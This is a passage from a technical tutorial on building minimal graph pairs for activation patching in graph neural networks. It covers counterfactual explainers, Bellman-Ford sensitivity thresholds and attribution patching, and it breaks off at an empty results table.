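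In the saturation task, which tests negative evidence, a one-layer network predicts whether a node has more red or more blue neighbours. He, Rafiey and colleagues used graphs of 2,000 nodes, with 10 red, 10 blue and the rest grey. For a node with a red majority, blue neighbours count against the prediction and grey ones are irrelevant, but GNNExplainer gives both an importance of zero. Patching can distinguish blue neighbours from grey ones. If a target has two red neighbours and one blue, swapping the colours of one red neighbour and a blue node elsewhere leaves one red neighbour and two blue. Restoring the changed neighbour's features gives a recovery of 1. The other two neighbours get 0, even though the majority depends on them, because their features are the same in both runs. Measuring their influence requires pairs that recolour them.

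### Swapping values between whole graphs: the CCSG study

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2025) took the opposite approach in *Large Language Model Enhancers for Graph Neural Networks*, swapping values between arbitrary graphs. The earlier example of a node whose class is the most common class among its neighbours comes from this interchange-intervention study. Its dataset, the Controlled Causal-Semantic Graph (CCSG), uses Wikipedia entries about spaceflight, computers and software as node texts. A frozen Llama 3 language model turns each text into a feature vector, and a four-layer graph convolutional network makes the prediction.

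The generator's rule serves as the causal model. In the node-level task, the model first computes the most common category among the nodes one, two and three steps from the target. It then combines the categories of nodes with those of their neighbours into two further variables, Φ₁ and Φ₂, where Φ₂ includes more distant neighbours. Finally, it maps these to one of three classes.

As in the adding network example, Gao and colleagues get the expected answer by replacing a variable in the causal model with its value from another graph. They then make the matching swap inside the neural network and compare its answer with the expected one. The loss is the average cross-entropy between the two answers over pairs of test graphs, so a perfect match gives 0 and assigning equal probability to three classes gives 1.10. For each layer, they search for the internal values that give the lowest loss when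 swapped.

| Variable | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Φ₁ | 0.638 | 0.541 | 2.483 | 1.844 | 0.790 |
| Φ₂ | 0.060 | 0.058 | 1.520 | 0.089 | 1.113 |

Gao and colleagues conclude that the node-level variables align best with layers 0 and 1, and that variables closer to the raw input tend to align with earlier layers. In the graph-level task, variables for small substructures also aligned with earlier layers than those for the whole topology. This general order is plausible, but the evidence for exact locations is weak. A loss of 0.541 corresponds to a typical probability of only 58% for the expected answer. For Φ₂, the probabilities are 94% at layers 0 and 1 and 91% at layer 3, so the best layers are only slightly better than layer 3.

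Layer 0 is presumably the input to the graph network. Swapping the input features of a whole neighbourhood can change its majority category before the network has computed a majority. A good match at layer 0 therefore shows that the swapped values determine the variable, but not that the network represents it at that layer.

All 500 test graphs in the node-level task were also in the training set of up to 3,000, so the results may partly reflect memorised examples. To save computation, Gao and colleagues also excluded pairs for which the swap changed nothing in the causal model. Those pairs would have tested whether the network's answer stays the same when it should. Without them, the test gives a smaller penalty to a set of internal values that carries too much information and so changes the answer too often.

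Arbitrary pairs can support the claim that a set of values behaves like a variable in the causal model, especially if the loss is near zero on new graphs. They are less suited to showing which node or layer carries that variable, because the two graphs also differ in their edges, size and all other variables. The CCSG generator could produce minimal pairs for this. For example, we could replace the texts of nodes two steps from the target until their most common category changes, while keeping all the edges and other texts the same. As a control, we could replace the same texts with others from the same category. The causal model would still give the expected answer in both cases.

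### Checks before patching

A planted pair can satisfy the generator's rule and still fail as an experiment, so it's worth checking a few things before patching.

One problem is redundant motifs. Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, treat motif tasks as rules of the form "there exists a copy of this subgraph". They prove that a subgraph can be sufficient for a prediction and still have a necessity score of zero. For example, if the rule is "the graph contains an edge" and the graph has several, any one edge is sufficient, but deleting it doesn't change the answer. An edit meant to remove a motif therefore has to break every copy, so it's often easier to start from a graph without the motif and insert one. ShapeGGen counts motifs, so a second house isn't redundant there, but a node may touch the same house through two edges. Deleting one of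 those edges leaves the label unchanged.

Motifs can also form by accident. Two identical structures can then have different labels, because the labels record what the generator planted. The nodes of an accidental house in the base graph, for example, are labeled "outside". The base graph in Tree-Cycles is a tree, so it contains no cycles. A BA graph in which each new node adds several edges can contain triangles, squares and houses, and the random edges in BA-Shapes can create more. The experimenter should count all copies of the motif in the target's receptive field before and after the edit, and discard the pair if the count changes by more than intended.

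The last check is whether the network responds to the motif at all. High accuracy isn't enough to establish this, as the edge-counting network for BA-2Motifs shows. One test is to apply the control flip described earlier to an edge of the base graph and compare its effect with that of the motif edit. If the motif edit doesn't have a clearly larger effect over many graphs, patching will mostly trace the effect of losing an edge, which both edits have in common.

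With two classes, the network may also detect only one of the motifs, for example by predicting "cycle" whenever it finds no house. Replacing a 5-cycle with a five-node path would then leave the prediction unchanged, while replacing a house with the same path would change it. Lu, Mills and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Level GNN Explanations via Rule-to-Graph Readout for Logit Reconstruction*, allow for this by approximating a network's output with rules that can require a subgraph to be present or absent. Removing one rule at a time shows how much that rule contributes to each class in the approximation, which can suggest which motif to edit. The resulting pair still has to be tested on the original network.

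## Counterfactual explanation methods as a source of pairs

With a planted motif, the experimenter knows the rule for the label and can choose the edit by hand. For a network trained on molecules or citations, it may be unclear which edit to try. Counterfactual explanation methods automatically search for a small change to the input that changes the model's prediction, so the original graph and the changed one look like a ready-made pair for patching.

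De Sanctis, De Sanctis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Edge Deletion*, write the search problem as

G* = argmin over G′ of Δ(G, G′), subject to Φ(G′) ≠ Φ(G)

where Φ is the trained network's predicted class and Δ is a distance between graphs, such as the number of changed edges. The constraint guarantees that the predicted class differs, and the minimisation favours small edits. If the method changes only edges or features, every node also keeps its identity. But the target property appears nowhere in the problem, so a solution may or may not change it.

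### CF-GNNExplainer

Trying every possible set of deletions quickly becomes impractical, since 20 edges already have about a million subsets. Lucic, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2022), in *CF-GNNExplainer*, replaced the exhaustive search with gradient descent. Their method explains the predicted class of one target node:

1. Take the adjacency matrix A of the target's receptive field.
2. Give every edge an adjustable number, starting at 1. These numbers form a matrix P̂.
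3. Apply a sigmoid, which squeezes each number into the range 0 to 1, and round the result at 0.5. This gives a perturbation matrix P of zeros and ones.
4. Multiply P and A entry by entry, so that a zero in P deletes an edge. Recompute the degrees and run the trained network with its weights frozen.
5. Compute a loss and use its gradient to adjust P̂.
6. Repeat up to 500 times, and return the graph with the fewest deletions among those that changed the prediction.

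The sigmoid of 1 is 0.73, so the search starts with all edges in place. An edge disappears when its number falls below 0.

If y is the original class and p(y) is the probability that the network now gives it, the loss is

L = [prediction unchanged] · log p(y) + β · (number of deleted edges)

The bracket is 1 until the prediction changes and 0 afterwards. At first, the search lowers the probability of the original class, with a penalty of β for each deleted edge. Once the prediction has changed, only the penalty remains, which pushes the search to restore deleted edges.

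Lucic and colleagues tested the method on BA-Shapes, Tree-Cycles and Tree-Grid, which has 3×3 grids in place of the cycles.

| Dataset | Nodes with a changed prediction | Mean edges deleted | Deletions all inside the motif |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Cycles | 79% | 2.09 | 94% |
| Tree-Grid | 93% | 1.47 | 96% |
| BA-Shapes | 61% | 2.39 | 96% |

The last column covers only nodes that the network classified as part of a motif. Random deletion changed every prediction, but on BA-Shapes it removed an average of 503 edges. CF-GNNExplainer's average of fewer than three deletions was a large improvement at the time, and the method is still a common baseline.

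### Adding edges and changing features

CF-GNNExplainer can't add edges because the gradient for each entry of P contains the matching entry of A as a factor, so it is zero wherever the graph has no edge. XPlore, which De Sanctis and colleagues introduce, avoids this by making the entries of the adjacency matrix themselves adjustable. Present edges start at 1 and absent ones at 0, with a little random noise. Gradient updates can then remove or add edges by moving entries across the threshold. XPlore also multiplies the node features by a second adjustable matrix.

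On 17 of 18 datasets, XPlore changed at least as many predictions as any of its six competitors. On the molecule dataset MUTAG, it changed the prediction for 68% of graphs, compared with 10% for CF-GNNExplainer. Much of the gain can come from rescaling features. On AIDS, a set of molecules screened for activity against HIV, XPlore changed 0.3% of predictions with edge edits alone and 30% when it could also rescale features.

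For patching, these edits have two drawbacks. First, XPlore multiplies features by numbers, which can't change a zero. It can turn a carbon atom's indicator from 1 into 0.6, which gives an atom type that never occurs in the data, but it can't turn the carbon into an oxygen. Second, the edits can be very large. On graphs with 64 nodes and about 64 edges, XPlore's edits outnumbered the original graph's structural elements by 7.6 to 1, which means hundreds of changes. A likely reason is that, according to the published formula, the noise puts about half of all absent edges into the first candidate graph, because the sigmoid of 0 is 0.5. De Sanctis and colleagues acknowledge the high edit distances and argue that similarity between graph embeddings (vectors that summarise whole graphs) matters more. For a patching pair, though, each extra edit is another possible cause of the output gap.

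COMBINEX, which Giorgi, Silvestri and Tolomei introduced in 2025, also changes both structure and node features.

*ATEX-CF* (Zhang, Khan and colleagues, 2026) explains node predictions and keeps the edits small by limiting the candidates. It considers deleting any edge near the target node, but it takes its candidate additions from GOttack, an adversarial attack that finds nodes whose connection to the target is likely to cause a misclassification. Each candidate edge has a number between −1 and 1. The method adds the edge if the number is above 0.5 and deletes it if the number is below −0.5. A budget limits the total, usually to five edits.

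Besides rewarding a changed prediction and charging for each edit, the loss has a plausibility penalty:

α₁ · Σ |deg′(v) − deg(v)| / (1 + deg(v)) + α₂ · Σ |c′(v) − c(v)|

Here c(v) is v's clustering coefficient, the share of pairs of its neighbours that are joined to each other, and both sums run over the nodes around the target. This is one of the few explainers that explicitly penalise degree changes, but the penalty is modest. In the house graph, deleting the edge a–b gives a degree term of 1/4 + 1/4 = 0.5, while the double edge swap that produces K(2,3) gives 0. Both edits remove the only triangle, so both have a clustering term of 1.67. With the default weights, the total penalty is 1.71 for the deletion and 2.83 for the swap, because the swap counts as four edits. If both edits change the prediction, the method therefore ranks the deletion above the swap, even though the deletion changes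 the edge count. The clustering term also penalises the change that an experimenter studying triangles wants.

On the citation network Cora, ATEX-CF changed 72% of predictions with 1.63 edits on average, compared with 49% and 1.70 edits for CF-GNNExplainer. Additions accounted for much of this result. When Zhang, Khan and colleagues penalized additions so heavily that the method stopped using them, the share of changed predictions fell from about 70% to 42%.

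### Learned generators

A third group of methods trains a model to produce counterfactual graphs. RSGG-CE uses a generative adversarial network, in which one network generates graphs and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. D4Explainer uses a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from graphs. These models learn from whole datasets, so their output may look more like real data than graphs found by following gradients alone. If a generator doesn't keep the original nodes, its output needs one of the matching methods described earlier.

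The method in *A Completion-Aware Framework for Impactful Counterfactual Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (Villia, Gouidis and colleagues, 2026) finds the subgraph that best supports the current prediction and deletes some of its edges. A link predictor, trained to guess missing edges in graphs of a chosen class, then proposes edges that would complete a pattern of that class. Before these steps, the method can optionally remove edges that look like noise, as long as the prediction stays the same. An experimenter who uses this option should take the cleaned graph, not the original, as the clean graph of the pair, because otherwise the pair also differs in the edges removed as noise.

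### A comparison of six explainers

Villia, Gouidis and Trahanias compared six counterfactual explainers on seven graph-level and four node-level datasets in *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* (September 2026). They measured how often each method changed the prediction, the number of edits, the drop in the original class's probability, the share of edits that touched the planted motif, the share of redundant edits, and running time. They also included a baseline that tries combinations of up to two random deletions and two random additions.

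The table gives their results for BA-2Motifs and for BBBP, a set of molecules labelled by whether they can cross the blood-brain barrier. CF-GNNExplainer is missing because it handles only node-level predictions.

| Method | BA-2Motifs: changed | Edits | Edits touching the motif | BBBP: changed | Edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random baseline | 100% | 1.0 | 60% | 65% | 1.6 |
| GCFExplainer | 100% | 4.3 | 45% | 100% | 16.8 |
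| CF² | 79% | 5.1 | 59% | 22% | 2.1 |
| D4Explainer | 88% | 36.7 | 44% | 90% | 10.5 |
| RSGG-CE | 96% | 8.5 | 32% | 34% | 4.7 |
| GIST | 57% | 29.6 | 27% | 38% | 28.0 |

No explainer was best on every measure. D4Explainer did well on the molecules but took more than five hours to train on them, while RSGG-CE took about a second. CF², which only deletes edges, made small edits but often failed to change the prediction.

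On BA-2Motifs, the random baseline changed the prediction for every graph with a single edge change, and in about 40% of the graphs that edge didn't touch the motif. This shows that something other than the motif can decide the tested network's prediction. An edge-counting network like the one in the previous section would behave this way, but the result doesn't prove that the tested network counts edges. The probability of the original class fell by 0.82 on average, so a large output gap isn't evidence that the edit changed the right property.

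Results for the same explainer also vary widely between studies. CF-GNNExplainer changed 79% of predictions on Tree-Cycles in its original paper but 39% in the comparison. On Cora, it changed 49% in the study by Zhang, Khan and colleagues and 100% in the comparison. The studies trained their own networks and used different settings, so a published success rate is a weak guide to how an explainer will perform on another network. "Fidelity" scores aren't comparable either, because these papers use the word for three different quantities. For example, Lucic and colleagues use it for the share of predictions that stay the same, where lower is better, but the comparison uses it for the drop in probability, where higher is better.

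### Changing the property or only the prediction

To decide what a pair can be used for, the experimenter has to check the right answer and the network's answer separately.

| | Prediction changes | Prediction stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| **True property changes** | Candidate pair for tracing the property | The network misses the change |
| **True property stays the same** | Model error or sensitivity to something else | Possible control edit |

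Explainers return only graphs from the left column, and they don't report which row a graph belongs to.

A loan example from Zhang, Khan and colleagues belongs in the top left cell. The rule approves applicants with an income above 5 and more than three connections. An applicant with an income of 6 and three connections is rejected. Adding one edge changes both the right answer and the prediction. Deleting edges can't do this because it only lowers the number of connections.

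The results of De Sanctis and colleagues on Tree-Cycles include a clear case for the bottom left cell. In their version, the network classifies whole graphs by whether they contain a cycle, and it classified every test graph correctly. CF-GNNExplainer changed the prediction for half of the graphs, and every graph it succeeded on had no cycle. Deleting edges can't create a cycle, so the right answer for the edited graphs was still "no cycle". Patching between such a graph and its edited copy would trace why the network wrongly predicts a cycle after many edges are removed, but it wouldn't show how the network detects real cycles.

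An unexpected example of the top right cell comes from one of Lucic and colleagues' baselines, which deletes every edge around the target node. An isolated node can't be part of a cycle or a grid. Yet on Tree-Cycles and Tree-Grid, this baseline didn't change the prediction for any motif node, so the networks still placed these nodes in a motif. The networks may have learned to recognise the tree and treat everything else as a motif, but this result alone doesn't establish that.

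In many real datasets, a structural edit can't change the true label. Adding a citation to the graph doesn't change a paper's topic, so all the changed predictions on Cora belong in the bottom row. Zhang, Khan and colleagues call the share of changed predictions the misclassification rate.

Lucic and colleagues distinguish counterfactual explanations from adversarial attacks mainly by intent, since the former are meant to explain a prediction and the latter to fool the model. They also cite the high share of deletions inside the motif as evidence that their examples aren't adversarial, which is a useful check for motif nodes. Intent doesn't affect a patching experiment, because the same pair of graphs gives the same recoveries whether an adversarial attack or an explanation method produced it.

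Pairs from the bottom left cell, where the edit changes only the prediction, are still a good place to start if the experimenter wants to know which shortcut a network uses. Patching can then show where the shortcut's information travels. The report should describe such an experiment as tracing a sensitivity.

Even a pair from the top left cell needs the checks on degrees, edge count and other statistics from the earlier sections, because a network that counts edges also changes its prediction when a house loses its chord.

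### Why explainers favour sensitive edges

A gradient-based search tends to choose the edges the output is most sensitive to. The five-node path network from the earlier sections shows how this affects patching. If each edge has an adjustable weight that starts at 1, the derivatives of node 0's output with respect to these weights are as follows.

| Edge | Derivative of the output | Drop when deleted | R, all nodes restored after layer 1 |
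|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 17 | 12 | 0.08 |
| 1–2 | 6 | 5 | 0.4 |
| 2–3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A gradient-based explainer first tries edge 0–1, the best edge for changing the prediction. This edge acts in all three layers, so it is the worst one for separating the layers.

Zhang, Khan and colleagues argue that attacks and counterfactual explanations tend to select the same edges because both search for the steepest drop in the margin between the original class and its closest rival. In their ablation on Cora, ATEX-CF changed 69% of predictions when the candidate additions came from the attack, but only 46% when they were chosen at random.

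Averaging over many pairs doesn't remove this bias, because the search favours the same kind of edge every time. If the network has one mechanism that reacts strongly to edges next to the target and another that combines weaker evidence from further away, explainer pairs will mostly show the first. Comparing them with pairs made by randomly chosen edits that change the same property would show how much the selection matters.

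The gradients can also fail in a network with attention, where a softmax makes the weights that a node gives its neighbours add up to 1. Zhang, Khan and colleagues show that the softmax multiplies the gradient for an edge by w(1 − w), where w is the edge's attention weight. With ten similar neighbours, w is 0.1 and the factor is 0.09. They say this is why CF-GNNExplainer produced no usable results on two attention-based networks. An explainer's failure to find a counterfactual is therefore weak evidence that the network ignores its edges.

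### Small output gaps

Most explainers have no reason to push the output far past the decision boundary. In CF-GNNExplainer and ATEX-CF, the prediction part of the loss switches off as soon as the class changes. Let m be the logit of the original class minus the logit of the new one. It is positive on the clean graph and negative on the corrupted one, so

gap = m_clean + |m_corrupted|

The search keeps the second term small, while the first depends on the network's confidence in its original prediction. The graphs that need the fewest edits are often those on which that confidence was already low, so the pairs an explainer finds can include an unusually large share with small gaps.

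In the comparison by Villia, Gouidis and Trahanias, CF-GNNExplainer changed the prediction for every tested node on Cora, but the original class's probability fell by only 0.137 on average. With two classes, if that fall were centred on 0.5, m would go from about 0.28 to −0.28, a gap of about 0.55. The gap can be larger on other datasets, since the average fall was 0.49 on BA-Shapes and 0.98 on Tree-Cycles.

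Recovery divides by the gap, so a small gap magnifies any side effect of a patch. For example, a site might carry exactly half of the effect, while the patch also shifts the output by 0.1 in either direction, perhaps because the patched vector contains the node's old degree.

| Gap | True recovery | Measured recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.48 to 0.52 |
| 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.32 to 0.68 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | −1.5 to 2.5 |

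One such pair can distort the mean recovery. With two pairs from the first row at 0.5 and one from the last row at −1.5, the mean is −0.17. Dividing the summed patch effects by the summed gaps gives 0.49, because pairs with tiny gaps then have little weight. Reporting this ratio along with the individual recoveries is safer than reporting the mean alone.

### Turning explainer output into patching pairs

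The following procedure is a proposal based on the conditions for a minimal pair and the problems described above. One of these studies measured part of the third step, but none measured the other steps.

1. **Keep the node map.** Save it with each pair, along with the list of edits. Run edge edits and feature edits separately, so that each pair changes one kind of input.
2. **Recompute the true property on both graphs.** For cycles, triangles or path lengths, a short program is enough. Set aside the pairs in which the property hasn't changed. If no rule gives the true label, as with a paper's topic, treat every pair as a test of sensitivity.
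3. **Remove unnecessary edits one at a time.** Undo an edit, and leave it undone if the property and the prediction both still differ from those of the clean graph. Repeat until every remaining edit is needed.
4. **Check degrees and validity.** Compare edge counts, degrees and connectivity, and apply any rules of the domain, such as the number of bonds an atom can form. If the degrees have changed, look for a double edge swap that has the same effect on the property, or add a control flip.
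5. **Require a minimum gap.** Choose the threshold before looking at any patching results, and report how many pairs it removed. If too few remain, change the explainer's stopping rule so that m has to fall below, say, −1 instead of 0.

ATEX-CF already removes edits one at a time, starting with those that have the smallest gradients. On Cora, this reduced the average from 1.71 to 1.62 edits without lowering the share of changed predictions. The reduction may be larger for other explainers. In the comparison, only 7% of the subsets of CF-GNNExplainer's edits on Cora left the prediction unchanged, so a smaller set would usually have been enough.

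ATEX-CF checks only the prediction when it undoes an edit, which can turn a good pair into a bad one. Suppose a network classifies a BA-2Motifs graph as a house if it has at least 26 edges, and the explainer deletes two edges from a 26-edge house graph, the chord a–b and one edge in the base graph. Either deletion alone changes the prediction. If the method undoes the chord deletion first, the house is intact again, and the remaining deletion changes the prediction but not the property, which here is whether the graph contains a house. Checking the property as well keeps the chord deletion and undoes the other one.

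Even then, patching the resulting pair would trace the edge count. Deleting only the base edge can serve as a control that reveals this, because it leaves the motif intact but changes this network's output by as much as deleting the chord does. The edits that the third step discards are therefore worth saving, because the explainer has already identified them as edges the network may be sensitive to.

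## Edge and weight changes in networks trained to run algorithms

A counterfactual explainer can change a network's prediction without changing the right answer, and in many real datasets it is hard to tell whether this has happened. It is easier in neural algorithmic reasoning, where neural networks, often graph networks, are trained to carry out classical algorithms such as finding shortest paths or sorting a list. After editing a graph, the experimenter can run the algorithm on both versions to get the right answer for each.

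The algorithm also gives the right value at every intermediate step. The CLRS-30 benchmark, which covers 30 algorithms from a standard textbook, supplies "hints" that record the state of each algorithm's variables as it runs (Bevilacqua, Nikiforou and colleagues, 2023, *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning with Causal Regularisation*). If a network predicts the hints as well as the final answer, the experimenter can measure an output after every step and build a graph pair that targets a particular step.

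### One step of Bellman-Ford

The Bellman-Ford algorithm finds the distance from a source node s to every other node. It gives s the estimate 0 and every other node a very large number B, and then repeats one update:

d_v(k+1) = min( d_v(k), min over u in N(v) of [ d_u(k) + w_uv ] )

Here d_v(k) is node v's estimate after k steps, and w_uv is the weight of the edge u–v. The neighbour that supplies the smallest value becomes v's predecessor, the node just before v on the shortest path. The update has the same form as a message-passing layer that takes the minimum over messages, where each message is the neighbour's estimate plus the edge weight, so one layer can carry out one step. The Gradient's *Neural algorithmic reasoning* uses this match to illustrate why some architectures learn certain algorithms more easily than others.

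An example graph has the edges s–a (weight 2), a–t (2), s–b (3) and b–t (3). After the first step, node a has the estimate 2 and node b has the estimate 3. In the second step, node t receives 4 from node a and 6 from node b, so its distance is 4 and its predecessor is node a.

| Edit | t's distance | t's predecessor | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | a | 10 |
| a–t to 3 | 5 | a | 11 |
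| a–t to 5 | 6 | b | 13 |
| b–t to 0.5 | 3.5 | b | 7.5 |
| a–t to 4 and b–t to 1 | 4 | b | 10 |

Raising the weight of a–t changes only the distance until the weight reaches 4. Above 4, the route through b is shorter, so b becomes the predecessor and the distance stays at 6 however high the weight goes. Lowering the weight of b–t below 1 also makes b the predecessor, but shortens the distance.

The last edit moves 2 units of weight from edge b–t to edge a–t. This changes t's predecessor without changing any distance or the total weight, so it suits a network that outputs predecessors. For a network that outputs distances, raising a–t to 3 is cleaner.

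All these edits change edges at t. A weight enters the computation at every layer, but in the exact algorithm the weight of a–t makes no difference until the second step. The estimates after the first step are the same in both runs, so there is no node to patch after the first layer. If the edit sets a–t to 5, the runs first differ in the message from a to t, which is 4 in the clean run and 7 in the corrupted run, and the experimenter has to patch that message.

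Raising the weight of s–a from 2 to 5 also changes t's distance to 6 and its predecessor to b. But with this change, a's estimate after the first step is 5 instead of 2, and patching a at that point gives a recovery of 1. The disadvantage is that a's distance changes too.

### How far a weight can move

The thresholds of 4 and 1 come from comparing the best route to t with the best alternative. If e is an edge on the shortest path, the path stays shortest until e's weight exceeds

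w(e) + (length of the best route that avoids e − current distance)

If e is not on the shortest path, the path stays shortest until e's weight falls below

w(e) − (length of the best route that uses e − current distance)

For a–t this gives 2 + (6 − 4) = 4, and for b–t it gives 3 − (6 − 4) = 1. If every route uses e, the first threshold is infinite, so raising the weight can change only the distance.

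This kind of calculation is called sensitivity analysis. In *Sensitivity Analysis for Shortest Path Problems and Maximum Capacity Path Problems* (2004), Ramaswamy, Orlin and Chakravarty find both limits for every edge of an undirected graph, given one path that has to remain optimal. Tarjan had earlier studied whole trees of shortest paths in *Sensitivity analysis of minimum spanning trees and shortest path trees* (1982). Fast methods matter for large graphs, but for graphs of a few dozen nodes it's enough to rerun the algorithm after each candidate edit.

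The rerun should use the same number of steps as the network. Suppose the route through b had an extra node, so that it took three edges to reach t. A two-step network can't reach t by that route, so its correct output for t would keep rising with the weight of a–t instead of levelling off. An experimenter who computed the threshold using an algorithm with no step limit would wrongly expect t's predecessor to change.

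A minimum spanning tree, the cheapest set of edges that connects all nodes, has different thresholds. Pettie (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Minimum Spanning Trees in Sub-Inverse-Ackermann Time*, states them as follows:

- An edge in the tree can fall to any weight. It can rise until it equals the lightest edge outside the tree that could replace it.
- An edge outside the tree can rise to any weight. It can fall until it equals the heaviest edge on the tree path between its endpoints.

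Pettie also credits Tarjan with a way to convert the shortest-path problem into this one in linear time. The two answers still change at different weights, which helps tell the algorithms apart. If b–t starts at 4 instead of 3, the minimum spanning tree is s–a, a–t and s–b.

| Edge | Shortest path to t changes | Minimum spanning tree changes |
|---|---|---|
| a–t, weight 2 | Above 5 | Above 4 |
| b–t, weight 4 | Below 1 | Below 3 |

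Lowering b–t from 4 to 2 therefore changes the minimum spanning tree, where b's predecessor becomes t instead of s, but does not change any shortest path or distance. The reverse happens in a triangle with edges s–a (2), a–t (2) and s–t (5), where lowering s–t to 3 makes it the shortest path to t but does not change the minimum spanning tree. A network that runs both algorithms should respond to each of these pairs on only one task.

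### Ties

If a–t has weight 4, both routes to t have length 6. The distance is still well defined, but t has two correct predecessors. *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning with Multiple Correct Solutions* (2024) studies such problems. Benchmarks usually store only one answer, so a network can be marked wrong for a valid output, and a patch that moves it from one valid answer to the other can appear to have damaged the output.

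Making all edge weights distinct, as Pettie does for simplicity, guarantees a unique minimum spanning tree but not unique shortest paths, because two paths with different edge weights can have the same total (1 + 4 = 2 + 3). Ties are common in unweighted graphs. In the four-node graph, breadth-first search, which explores outward from the source one step at a time, could give t either a or b as its predecessor. The experimenter can keep only target nodes with a single correct predecessor, or sum the network's probabilities for all correct predecessors.

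Near-ties between routes are also a problem, because a trained network computes distances with small errors. With a–t at 4.1, the two routes differ by only 0.1, and the network may pick either. Raising a–t to 6 widens the margin to 2 and leaves the distance at 6. The weight can be raised this way as long as it stays within the range seen in training.

Depth-first search follows one branch as far as it can before turning back, so its result can depend on the order in which it visits nodes. The CLRS-30 version always visits the unvisited neighbour with the smallest position number. Suppose s, x and y form a triangle and x has a smaller position number than y. A search from s visits x and then y. If x and y swap position numbers, the search visits y and then x, which changes the predecessors of both nodes although the edges stay the same. Two graphs that differ only in this swap are therefore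 a valid minimal pair for depth-first search, although the swap would not affect shortest distances.

### Edits that leave the next step unchanged

A control edit should leave the algorithm's output unchanged. The most closely matched control for raising a–t from 2 to 5 is raising b–t from 3 to 6. Both edits add 3 to the weight of an edge at t, but the second leaves every distance and predecessor unchanged. Node t receives the changed message from b, and the message from a is still smaller. If the network's output changes anyway, the network departs from the algorithm, perhaps because it responds to the total weight or only approximates the minimum.

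Bevilacqua and colleagues used such edits for training. They split the algorithm's state at each step into a part that determines the next step and a part that can change without affecting it. Bubble sort, for example, begins by comparing the first two numbers in a list. The lists 2, 1, 3 and 2, 1, 5, 3 therefore have the same first step, while 2, 5, 1, 3 has a different one.

For shortest paths and spanning trees, their edit adds a group of nodes disconnected from the original graph. For depth-first search, it attaches new nodes with larger indices to the node the search is entering, which leaves everything up to that step unchanged but may alter later steps. They then trained the network to represent the shared step the same way in both graphs and tested it on inputs larger than those it had seen in training.

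| Algorithm | Standard training | With the added objective |
|---|---|---|
| Bellman-Ford | 96.7% | 95.5% |
| Floyd-Warshall (all shortest paths) | 46.5% | 72.2% |
| Strongly connected components | 38.5% | 76.8% |
| Heapsort | 32.1% | 95.2% |

These scores also reflect a second change, extra hints that reverse the direction of pointers, but adding those hints alone left Floyd-Warshall at 46.3% and heapsort at 49.1%. The large gains suggest that, for at least some algorithms, ordinary training leaves networks sensitive to parts of the input that the algorithm ignores. It is therefore worth measuring the effect of an answer-preserving edit on the network under study instead of assuming it is zero.

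Not all of Bevilacqua and colleagues' edits transfer to patching. Their network lets every node exchange messages with every other and takes the graph's edges as features, so added nodes can affect the computation even if they aren't connected to the original graph. In a network that sends messages only along edges, such nodes can't affect the original ones, so the control is too easy. Some of their edits to sorting inputs are only approximate, which is fine for training but would leave a real change of answer in a control pair. The safer procedure is to make a random edit, run the algorithm, and keep the edit only if the next step is the same. They mention this option but didn't use it because of the computation it requires, which is manageable for a few hundred pairs.

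A weight change can also alter an intermediate step while preserving the final answer. With an added edge s–t of weight 5, the four-node graph gives t an estimate of 5 after the first step and 4 after the second. Raising the weight to 6 changes the first estimate to 6 but not the second. Both graphs then have the same final answer, so patching has no difference in the final output to recover, and the experimenter would have to measure the network's predicted hint after the first step.

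### Attribution patching

Testing every connection in a network by activation patching takes one run per connection for each pair. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. For a connection from component i to component j, the estimate is

(z′_i − z_i) · g_j

where z_i and z′_i are the values of component i in the clean and corrupted runs, and g_j is the gradient of the output measure at j, usually taken in the clean run. This is a first-order Taylor approximation, meaning that it treats the network as a straight line between the two values. *Beyond Patching* (2026) gives the cost as two forward passes and one backward pass, whatever the number of connections. It also points out that the common versions all need an aligned corrupted input, which is feasible for templated tasks but much harder to build for less regular behaviour.

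The minimum function bends where its two smallest inputs are equal, and the edits that cross this bend are exactly those that change a predecessor. In the four-node graph, t's distance is the smaller of the messages from a and b. The table shows the effect of patching the message from a.

| Pair | Direction | True change at t | Gradient estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| a–t raised to 3 | Noising | +1 | +1 |
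| a–t raised to 5 | Noising | +2 | +3 |
| a–t raised to 5 | Denoising | −2 | 0 |

In the last row, the estimate uses the gradient from the corrupted run. In that run the minimum comes from b, so a small change in a's message has no effect, and the estimate is zero even though the patch's true recovery is 1.

Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the gradient over several inputs between the corrupted and clean ones. With 20 evenly spaced inputs, the noising estimate becomes 2.1, close to the true value of 2, but this takes roughly 20 times as much computation. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) instead learns the pattern of errors from exact patches and applies it to other components. Anyone using attribution patching on a network with minimum or maximum aggregation should at least use exact patching to check the highest-scoring connections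 and a sample of those with scores near zero.

### MINAR and the ten-connection circuit

He and colleagues adapted attribution patching to graph networks in MINAR, which was mentioned at the beginning. Since every neuron has a separate value at each node v, they average over the nodes:

score(i, j) = (1 / |V|) · Σ over v of ( z′_i(v) − z_i(v) ) · g_j(v)

They then average over graph pairs and take the absolute value. To build a circuit, they take the highest-scoring connection and add the input-to-output path through it with the highest total score. They repeat this K times. Adding complete paths guarantees that the circuit is connected, so it can run on its own.

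Averaging over nodes works well when the corruption changes the whole graph, but with a minimal pair it makes the score depend on graph size. If only one node's output changes, the score is divided by 200 in a 200-node graph and by 4 in a four-node graph. This doesn't affect the ranking of connections within one graph, but small graphs dominate an average over graphs of different sizes. He et al. note that other ways of pooling can replace the mean. For minimal pairs, a sum, or an average over only the nodes whose output changes, would avoid the problem.

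The first test used a two-layer network with minimum aggregation, trained to compute distances over two steps of Bellman-Ford. The training set came from *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, which proves that a network that minimises a sparsity-regularised loss on a few small graphs must implement the algorithm. The training graphs had at most six nodes, and the test graphs had up to 200.

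As mentioned earlier, attribution patching found the ten connections, out of 18,240, that theory predicted would be enough.

| Version of the network | Error on test graphs |
|---|---|
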